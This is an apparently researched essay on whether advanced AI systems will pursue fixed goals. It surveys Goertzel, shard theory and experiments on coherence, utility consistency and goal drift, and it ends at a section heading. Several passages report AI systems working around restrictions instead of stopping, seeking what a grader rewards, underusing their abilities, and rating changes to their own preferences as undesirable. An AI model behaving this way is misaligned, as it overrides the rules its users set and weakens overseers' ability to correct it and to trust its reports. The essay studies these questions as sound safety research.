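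The new term settles part of the dispute, since people can fear the Mickey Mouse machine without calling it intelligent. But it doesn't show that real systems will use that power to serve a fixed preference. A system could be excellent at achieving whatever people ask of it, yet want little when nobody is asking.

Goertzel answered that describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser might be like a dog describing a person as an "eating and mating power". People do eat and mate, but most of what they do makes little sense in those terms. Goertzel presented this as a bet about minds nobody has seen. A description that misses this much may still include the part that matters. People have cleared a large share of the world's forests to grow food, and an animal that knew only that people eat could have predicted some of that. If human concepts fit superhuman minds badly, it is also hard to be confident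 that those minds would avoid goals people find pointless.

### Would a superintelligence care only about pi?

Goertzel accepted that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but thought it matters more which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely in practice. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world the probability of a mind having a given goal varies with its level of intelligence. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi would be no less possible than one that values human welfare, and probably easier to build. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He argued that calculating pi is a simple operation that doesn't need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence with that goal would probably end up pursuing something else.

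A reader replied beneath the dialogue that people already devote much of their lives to pi. They prove theorems about it, invent faster ways to calculate it and build custom supercomputers for the calculations. This is a good reply to the claim that the goal gives a great mind too little to do. It is weaker evidence about a mind with no other goal, because the people who study pi also have friends and other interests.

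Neither side had evidence about the kinds of minds they were debating. At the end of the exchange, Goertzel remarked that intuition was guiding the reasoning on both sides. The Singularity Institute's staff were close to certain that a superhuman AI built without a theory of safety would destroy humanity, but their arguments showed only that it plausibly might. Goertzel admitted to the same gap in his own case. He strongly expected a well-raised OpenCog to be benevolent, but could argue only that it might be.

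### Intelligence that forms its own goals

Goertzel later found a fuller version of his position in a theory called open-ended intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, start from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that this definition takes for granted a ready-made agent, a separate environment and a goal. A goal sets a problem to solve, but general intelligence begins earlier, with forming or noticing the problem. In the library's case, somebody had to notice that people lacked books before anyone could set a target for loans.

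Weinbaum and Veitas argue that an agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and they want to explain how it gets one. They say it would be absurd to keep the definition of intelligence general by giving the agent a universal goal that includes every possible goal, because whatever the agent did to achieve some parts of that goal would work against others.

They answer that intelligence is a process in which many different interacting agents, such as neurons, insects or people, become better coordinated until groups of them form new individuals. Coordination can grow when agents change whom they interact with, as when people in a crowd with several languages seek out others who speak their own, or when they change how they behave towards each other. Both kinds of change are local, and no agent has to aim at the overall pattern.

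Weinbaum and Veitas think that a mind's values begin as a conflicting mixture and become stable through interaction, much as prices do in a large market. Sellers in different places may at first ask very different prices for the same goods. As buyers and sellers exchange information, the differences shrink, and the price that emerges then guides what everyone does.

The theory is hard to test. Its proposed measure of coordination adapts information integration, an idea from neuroscience. It is high when agents' signals depend on one another but each agent's behaviour remains distinct. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture what the signals mean to the agents, or whether influence runs in both directions. They are unsure whether the process can be measured in general. They had also not built a working simulation, which they hoped would show whether truly open-ended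 systems are possible in practice.

They see the process at work in the evolution of life, the development of brains and the organisation of beehives. These are good examples of complex abilities arising without an overall goal. But they concern how minds and groups form, and a process without a goal can produce a creature that has one. Evolution, for example, produced Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned to abolish the slave trade. The theory also implies that settled values resist change and become part of the individual's identity. An AI could therefore form its goals in an open-ended way and then pursue them in a tightly organised way.

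### A paperclip maximiser by another name

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, used the theory against Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He argued that a person's goals are constantly shifting ideas with limited influence on behaviour. The psychological evidence supports this only in part, since most everyday actions match an intention. Goertzel described OpenCog as far more goal-driven than any human, but expected its formal goals only to guide a real system's behaviour. Other processes would also shape that behaviour and could help redefine the system's goals, so the goals its programmers chose might only get it started.

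Goertzel compares this to child development. A growing child gets better at obtaining toys but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. An AI that always maximised its original goals could gain knowledge and skill but would never develop in this sense.

This kind of development might lead an AI to abandon goals that people would like it to keep, as well as pointless ones. In the same essay, Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, if free to modify itself, would probably stop pursuing them eventually. He disagrees with them mainly about whether this would lead to human extinction.

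In a later post, *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel defines intelligence in a way that excludes a paperclip maximiser. He says an open-ended intelligence maintains itself as an individual and also transforms itself beyond its present form. It would not cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy it as an individual. Goertzel accepts that a paperclip maximiser may still be possible, but he would call it a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence.

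Whether a system is called intelligent doesn't change how dangerous it is, since atom bombs are dangerous without being intelligent. The post also brings final goals back into the theory. Goertzel describes preserving oneself and surpassing oneself as the core goal of every open-ended intelligence, which its other goals tend to serve. Such a system might drop any project without warning, but it would have a lasting reason to protect its own existence. The instrumental convergence thesis also predicts self-preservation as a goal, so open-endedness wouldn't remove that source of conflict with people.

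### A fixed goal around general skills

Many arguments about AI risk are based on a system with a wide range of skills and an outer layer that holds one final goal. The outer layer decides which skill to use and when, and nothing the system learns changes the goal. In a 2022 post called *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called such systems "wrapper-minds" and asked why anyone should expect an advanced AI to be one, since people are generally intelligent and don't work this way.

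In the library, a wrapper-mind would have skills such as cataloguing, advising readers and repairing books, but would use each one only when doing so raised the number of loans. It would lend empty boxes if those counted as loans. For a human librarian, learning to advise readers usually involves coming to care whether they like the book, and no separate part of the librarian's mind holds a master goal that this caring serves.

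However, a collection of skills may not be enough when circumstances are new. If the library floods, cataloguing and advising readers are both useless, and the system has to work out what to do instead. It will cope better if it can compare very different actions by their results, which requires some standard for judging them. Training may favour such a standard, since o3's sensitivity to its grader across very different tasks looks like one concern directing many skills.

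That objection explains why a capable system might need a standard for choosing between its skills, but not why the standard must be permanent or the only one. A language-model agent can take its standard from each new instruction, and a person in a flooded library would think about the readers' safety, the rare books and getting home. So nostalgebraist's question is still a fair one to ask anyone who treats a fixed goal as the default.

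### Values tied to situations

Shard theory describes what a mind without a wrapper might contain. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, and *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* summarises their main example. A baby who enjoys the taste of juice learns to grab the juice pouch when it is near, then to move around looking for it, and later to picture where it might be. Each step leads to a reward, so each becomes more likely in similar situations. A "shard" is an influence on behaviour that forms this way and becomes active in certain contexts. On this view, values are collections of shards. The same might be true of AI systems, since developers often train them by reinforcement too.

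When several shards are active, each pushes the mind towards plans like those that strengthened it in the past, and the mind adopts a plan that enough of them favour. A library AI might have one shard that responds to confused readers and another that responds to torn pages. Neither would be a means of maximising loans, and the second might have no effect on a day with no torn pages.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Pope added that values affect which plans occur to people as well as how they choose between them. When people are asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think first of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body out, although that would also get her out. A system that searched through all possible plans would find the explosion and need a criterion for rejecting it. A mind with human-like habits of thought might never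 consider it.

Pope also had mild doubts that any method could align an AI to an arbitrary goal. He thinks that goals are learned and can differ from the target of the training. GPT-4, for example, was trained to minimise its errors in predicting text, but that is not its goal. Pope suggested that people had arrived at the orthogonality thesis by introspection and by ways of thinking that did not predict deep learning. Filan asked whether introspection shouldn't be a good guide if, as Pope believes, human brains learn much as AI does. Pope answered that introspection shows what a trained mind is doing at one moment, but little about how different training would have shaped it. His answer weakens one source of support for the idea that an AI could have any goal, but doesn't show that training can't produce arbitrary goals.

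Filan also noted that much of what comes to mind when people plan is just familiar or easy, and asked how to distinguish values from other habits. Pope answered that people want to keep their values. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that improved their JavaScript until it was better than their Python, but most people want to stay good people. The distinction is useful, but a mind made of shards that wants to keep its values has a reason to examine and reorganise itself, which leads to the main objection to the theory.

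Shards can interfere with each other. Suppose the library AI spends 10 minutes on each enquiry and 30 on each repair, but drops its current task whenever it sees a torn page or a puzzled visitor. In an eight-hour day it finishes 18 enquiries and 6 repairs, and loses two hours to interruptions. If it set aside half the day for each kind of work, it could finish 24 enquiries and 8 repairs. This timetable would serve both shards better, so a mind able to rearrange itself has a reason to adopt it. Enough such agreements could turn the collection of shards into something close to a utility maximiser, and some defenders of shard theory accept that this would happen to many minds of this kind.

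They expect the agreement to reflect what the shards already value. One argument for this appears in a reply to Nate Soares's *Contra Shard Theory in the Context of the Diamond Maximizer*, a critique of a proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. An agent that judges its options mainly by how many diamonds they lead to won't adopt a utility function that it expects to produce none. According to the same reply, the process could still go wrong. An agent can reject only the results it foresees, and it judges them by its own values. If training gave the library AI a preference for tidy shelves and its developers never noticed, a careful agreement between its shards would preserve that preference too.

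The theory describes both simple reactions, such as reaching for a visible pouch, and sophisticated influences that negotiate with one another, but it explains much less clearly how the first become the second. It also lacks a mathematical definition of a shard that would let researchers find one in a network and predict what it will do.

### Possible, likely and lasting

A mind can be both capable and loosely organised, because people are. Such minds may also be able to exceed human intelligence. The library calculation suggests that any physical mind will need shortcuts, however fast it is, because the number of possible plans grows much faster than its computing power. This doesn't rule out a tightly goal-driven superintelligence, which could use shortcuts and keep checking that they serve its goal. Goertzel's stronger claim, that a brilliant mind with a pointless goal isn't feasible,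 rests on intuition.

Whether developers will build loosely organised minds depends mostly on training. Reinforcing whatever works in each situation could well produce many influences that are each active only in certain contexts, in line with shard theory, and nothing in the process obviously creates a separate place for a permanent goal. But the same training rewards finishing long tasks and can teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards in every situation. A likely result is a system that is loosely organised inside but pursues each assigned task single-mindedly. Such a system would be more loosely organised than the wrapper-mind, but perhaps not more so than a person.

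It is much less certain that loose organisation would last as systems became more capable. A system that understands itself better can find and settle more of its own conflicts. But each new skill brings new conflicts, and researchers have begun to test the claim that smarter systems are less coherent. Goertzel argues that competition would favour systems that don't insist on keeping the same utility function, because they would be free to create more powerful successors very different from themselves. However, a system concerned only with creating the most powerful successor is already tightly organised around a single goal.

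A mind also has more incentive to settle some conflicts than others. The library AI benefits from its timetable every day, but working out in advance what it would do in every rare emergency takes computation and may never prove useful. Such a mind could become very orderly in its usual work and remain loosely organised elsewhere. It might run the library for years without settling whether it would save the rare books or the catalogue in a flood.

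## What do experiments on current AI systems show?

The claim that smarter systems are less coherent began with a small survey. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein noticed that fears of a superintelligence pursuing one wrong goal depend on the untested assumption that coherence grows with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein asked for help from 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence without knowing the hypothesis.

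In all four groups, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. This result compares machines with living things directly, but it is based on opinions about the models of early 2023. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how rarely the entity undermines itself. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans.

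Even if the raters were right, a less coherent system can achieve more than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, a system with a capability of 20 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 18, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50.

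### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements of how AI models make mistakes. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose a model repeatedly answers a question with four options. If it picks the same wrong option every time, all its error is bias. If it is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, two-thirds of its squared error is variance. The study's main measure, error incoherence, is then:

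error incoherence = variance / error

This share reveals nothing about how large the error is, as two invented models show.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Stronger model | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The stronger model's error is twenty times smaller than the weaker model's, and its answers vary less. But its error incoherence is much higher, because its bias has fallen even faster than its variance. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean a model behaves erratically most of the time.

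The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but are now several generations old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. The researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt at a software problem passed. For the safety questions that had no fixed options, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how much these lists varied. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

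### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

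An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has already gone wrong, rather than the cause of its incoherent errors. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. With o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. Averaging can't be applied to actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

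The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. They recorded the optimiser's steps from many starting points and trained models of different sizes to predict the next step from the current position. Each model then produced its own path, starting each step from where its last prediction had ended. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining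 error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM accepts that the study could fairly have reported a link between incoherence and task length, but disputes its conclusions about model size. For example, error incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence inconsistent, and the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

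RobertM also objects that the measure doesn't distinguish inability from a wrong goal. The smallest imitation optimisers got stuck partway down the valley, which counts as bias even though they had the right goal and only lacked the ability to reach it. Conversely, a model that hid a harmful goal and answered every test question correctly would show no bias.

The cause of the incoherence is also uncertain. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate it, but they suggest that language models are systems that move from state to state, and that only a vanishingly small share of all such systems behave like optimisers of a fixed goal. RobertM replies, with an argument borrowed from Claude Opus 4.5, that only a vanishingly small share produce grammatical English either, yet training produced systems that do. This answers the general argument well, but it leaves open how much training a model would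 need to pursue one goal reliably for a month.

The study's defenders conceded that it had measured only whether errors are consistent across attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The difference matters for judging danger. Suppose ten copies of an agent each settle on a different wrong aim and pursue it persistently for a week. Their errors would vary greatly between copies, so error incoherence would be high even though each copy was strongly goal-driven.

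The same measurement would be hard to take on people, because someone who answers a question thirty times remembers the earlier answers, while a model normally starts afresh. The study therefore can't show whether larger models are more or less coherent than people, but it is evidence against assuming that they automatically fail more consistently than smaller ones.

### Scoring goal pursuit directly

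Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it by how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under random guessing

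Their example is a mouse in a corridor with cheese at one end. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, about −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always ran towards the cheese and 0 for one that ran either way at random.

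A system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure tests whether its behaviour is related to the cheese by more than chance. The highest possible score also grows with the number of choices, so a mouse that faced ten such corridors could score up to 6.9. A person and a machine would therefore have to face the same decisions for a comparison of their scores to be fair.

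A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities should let it achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. The researchers first tested separately how well the model could estimate a single block's height, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose two random blocks would make a 16 cm tower on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17.8 cm, and the model builds one of 17.2 cm. It has gained 1.2 cm over random blocks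 out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is about 0.67.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities, although the tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

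The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the tests measured a fairly general trait. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also broadly matched the results of a persistence test, in which a tower collapsed during building and the model could rebuild it or give up. Psychologists test people in similar ways, for example by timing how long they work on anagrams that may have no solution. Everitt and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have slacked more than the models did. They also point out that developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring.

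Irrelevant objects can also distract a model that can do its task. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b always reached the goal when it had to fetch a key and unlock a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another test, with two equally short routes to the goal, the model took the one through a square with a useless key 67% of the time. It may have learned that keys in games are usually worth collecting. A person who has played many such games might also go for the key.

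### Do models have one ranking of outcomes?

A system could use its abilities fully in each task but have contradictory preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

The researchers counted how often models had circular preferences like the hotel-booking agent's. There are eight ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons among three outcomes, and two of them form a circle, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences in 25% of sets of three. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

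Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μₓ* and a spread *σₓ*, and predicts how often the model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* has 0, both with a spread of 0.7, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. This kind of function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the average value of the possible prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

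When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This fits Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, but the models only rated descriptions of such futures and didn't have to decide whether to resist a real change.

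These results don't show that models have more consistent preferences than people. The consistency test on Dutch adults used budgets instead of pairs of outcomes, so its scores can't be compared directly with the models' scores. People's circular preferences mostly involve options they value almost equally, and serious cases are rare once researchers allow for random variation. Like people, the largest models discounted future money hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more slowly.

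### Testing choices that the models carry out

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment they chose which of two questions to answer, and in another which of two professional tasks to do.

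More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of circles was −0.67. But some models tended to pick an option because of its position, which can create circles by itself. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for the questions was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. The trend is therefore fairly well supported for questions and uncertain for professional work.

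The models' preferences were often unrelated to the work developers want from them. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and almost always preferred questions similar to those they would choose to write about on their own. The researchers also gave them free time with web access and other tools, which GPT-5.4 used to read astronomy news. More capable models did more in this time and covered more topics.

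A system that cared only about finishing its assignments would have no reason to prefer tasks involving metaphors to tasks involving temperatures. The models' preferences look more like a person's likes and dislikes, though Wang and colleagues had no human comparison group. A model that avoids a tedious task when it has a choice may still do it properly when it has none, just as an employee who would rather not do the accounts may do them well when nobody else is available.

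### Fitting a utility function to medical decisions

Outcomes in real decisions are usually uncertain, so a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two in simplified medical cases. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition, and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated how much weight on each kind of mistake best explained the model's choices.

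For instance, suppose the penalty is 5 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. A consistent doctor would rule out the illness when its probability is below 10%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If a model put the probability at 60% and deferred, its decision wouldn't fit these penalties.

The researchers counted how many of each model's decisions fitted the costs they had calculated, and how many fitted the costs the model reported using.

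| Model | Fits costs the model reported | Fits costs inferred from its choices | Fits inferred costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models were moderately consistent, and much more so when they were given a probability. But the probability also made them less willing to defer and changed the costs implied by their choices, which would have stayed the same for a model with a fixed utility function. Some of the consistency without the probability was easy to achieve, because several models deferred in almost every case, and one set of costs can explain a decision that hardly ever changes.

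The models described their own priorities poorly. People can make the same mistake, like the participants who overlooked the influence of habit. When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved the wrong way.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. If both cost $150, raising the second room's price by $60 should make the two equally attractive. But the model might answer $25 when asked directly how large that rise should be. Ford and colleagues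 found large disagreements of this kind that remained after they averaged repeated answers, so no single utility function could explain a model's estimates.

This test is stricter than checking for circular preferences, because the amounts have to agree as well as the order. The results are weak evidence about a model's own goals, since the models were estimating a person's preferences. But an agent that books travel for someone has to make such estimates, and it could pursue the resulting plan very efficiently even though its estimate of what the user wants changes with the wording of the question.

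### Do preferred outcomes motivate models?

A consistent ranking matters more if a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of those the researchers had set aside for checking.

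The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the model had ranked that outcome high, and in the other it had ranked it low. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promises. If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

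| Comparison | Share of contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the entries, although the other results show that the models could have written better ones and that the judges would have noticed. The models wrote poor entries for harmful outcomes, which shows that they sometimes respond to the consequences described in a prompt.

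Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that the top outcomes motivate it in other settings. This is a strong objection to treating the rankings found by Mazeika and colleagues as goals. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment can't exclude every kind of motivation. A model may have treated the sponsor as fictional, or tried equally hard for any acceptable cause, as a conscientious translator would. Tests of reward-seeking, such as those on o3, found that a model's beliefs about a grader changed its behaviour, so an incentive that resembles one from training may have more effect.

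### Holding a goal under pressure

The *Technical Report* on goal drift tested whether agents keep a goal when their surroundings push them towards another. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might read that its competitors were earning more, or hear from unhappy shareholders. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

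The researchers scored drift by comparing how the agent invested with and without the pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies normally but 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The researchers tested four models from 2024. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

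Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A human fund manager whose shareholders kept complaining would also wonder whether the original instructions still applied. The effect of the firmer wording supports this explanation, since that wording left less room to read the messages as a change of plan. The simulation had no human managers, so it can't show whether people would have held out longer.

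Another part of the experiment is harder to explain as good judgement. The agents first had to pursue profits as a step towards their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they did so, the worse they were at switching to the main goal. Drift was also associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record. An agent that keeps buying oil shares because it has often bought them before is acting from something like habit.

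*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to this experiment, concludes that pressure from an agent's context, which includes the record of its past actions, can undermine its goal. How persistently an agent pursues a goal therefore depends partly on its records and instructions, which developers can edit much more easily than they could change a person's habits.

### Too much persistence and too little

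Agents in real use can continue when they should stop, or give up too early. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July 2026, *Fortune* reported on models that give up on tasks early. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time, some of the weaker ones became confused by the tools and ended their sessions early.

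Working around a restriction takes flexibility and some planning, but it also shows that the agent is pursuing only part of what its users want. Suppose a manager asks an agent to collect prices from 50 websites without logging in to any of them. If the agent creates an account on the last site, it completes the list but breaks the rule against logging in. As in o1's security test, this behaviour doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task.

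Giving up early is just as ambiguous. An agent that stops after 30 sites may have lost track of the task, reached a time limit, or correctly judged that the remaining sites would not allow the search. Only the first is a failure of goal pursuit. The unfinished list alone doesn't show which happened, so Everitt and colleagues measured what their models could do before judging how fully the models used those abilities to pursue the goal.

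Reports of incidents show that both faults occur, but they are poor evidence of how often, because an agent that meets a restriction and stops is rarely reported. People also bend rules to meet deadlines and abandon tedious jobs. To find out whether AI agents do either more often, researchers could give people and agents the same tasks with the same restrictions, include some tasks that can't be completed within the rules, and count how many in each group stop when they should.

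## Would tightly goal-driven and loosely organised systems exist side by side?

Companies already sell AI systems that answer a question and stop, and others that work on a task for hours. One kind might eventually displace the other, or each might keep the work that suits it. Both have happened with older technologies. Cars replaced nearly all working horses within a few decades. Aeroplanes replaced ships for most ocean passengers, but ships still carry most ocean cargo.

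### Three kinds of coexistence

Tightly goal-driven and loosely organised systems can coexist in one economy. Suppose a seaport uses AI services to translate customs forms and forecast ship arrivals, and a shipping company uses a goal-driven agent to cut its costs. The agent may deal with the port's services every day without replacing them.

Tight and loose organisation can also coexist inside a single system. The port might build an agent that plans around one goal, clearing ships quickly, and calls on the translation and forecasting services whenever it needs them. The translation service would still only translate.

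Finally, a group can be more or less goal-directed than its members. A hundred simple programs, each controlling one crane, might together clear ships as persistently as a single planner. Ten cost-cutting agents from rival shipping companies might each be tightly goal-driven but together cause a queue that raises costs for all ten companies.

Ngo expects a group's behaviour to depend heavily on how its members interacted during training. AIs that mainly cooperated are more likely to form a group that acts as one goal-directed agent, even if no member is highly agentic. Competition would make the group less coherent and might also teach each member to seek short-term influence over the others. Copies of a single agent should understand one another well and largely share their goals, so researchers might be able to predict the group's behaviour by studying one copy.

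People can be part of such a group too. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that a navigation app only lists routes, but many drivers follow them. By finding the quickest route for each driver separately, the app can slow traffic across a whole area. A survey of individual systems could therefore be a poor guide to how an economy full of them will behave.

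### Grace's two pictures

To illustrate how the argument for AI risk could fail, Grace sketches two hypothetical futures in which systems close to utility maximisers are rare or absent. In one, AI systems with many different goals spread through the economy. Some trade shares, make films or direct traffic, while others try to win an election for the Democrats or make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system plans strategy and forecasts the market, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers built it to behave like someone running a shop. Any system's utility function would be as hard to work out as a person's or a company's is now.

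In the other future, customers mostly buy systems that turn an input into an output, such as text and image generators. Companies that try to build non-agentic AI succeed easily, and nobody ever sees an incoherent AI make itself more coherent. A few systems are at least as agentic as people, but they make up a small part of the economy.

Since Grace wrote this in 2022, AI has developed more like the future full of varied pseudo-agents than the one dominated by generators. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that AI companies are now trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. But the agents they sell mostly take on one assignment at a time, which is closer to Grace's Walmart system than to a machine that would do anything for Walmart.

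Grace also argues that strong agents might not take over all the work, because they would be competing with people who have equally advanced tools. An agent can consider the final goal at every step and loses no time passing work back and forth, which matters a lot for brief, frequent tasks. Similarly, someone quick at mental arithmetic will use it all day in shops, but anyone buying a house has time to get out a calculator. Grace therefore imagines agents handling fast-changing situations while people with tools do most of the large, one-off jobs, such as advanced science. Where the two perform about equally well, customers may prefer the people because they can't verify what an agent values.

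The example of science now looks doubtful. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have already contributed to research in chemistry, physics and astronomy. A large research project consists of thousands of small tasks, and the delays in passing each one between a person and a tool add up. The point about trust is stronger, since it applies to any job where a mistake would be serious and hard to detect.

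### Drexler's bounded services

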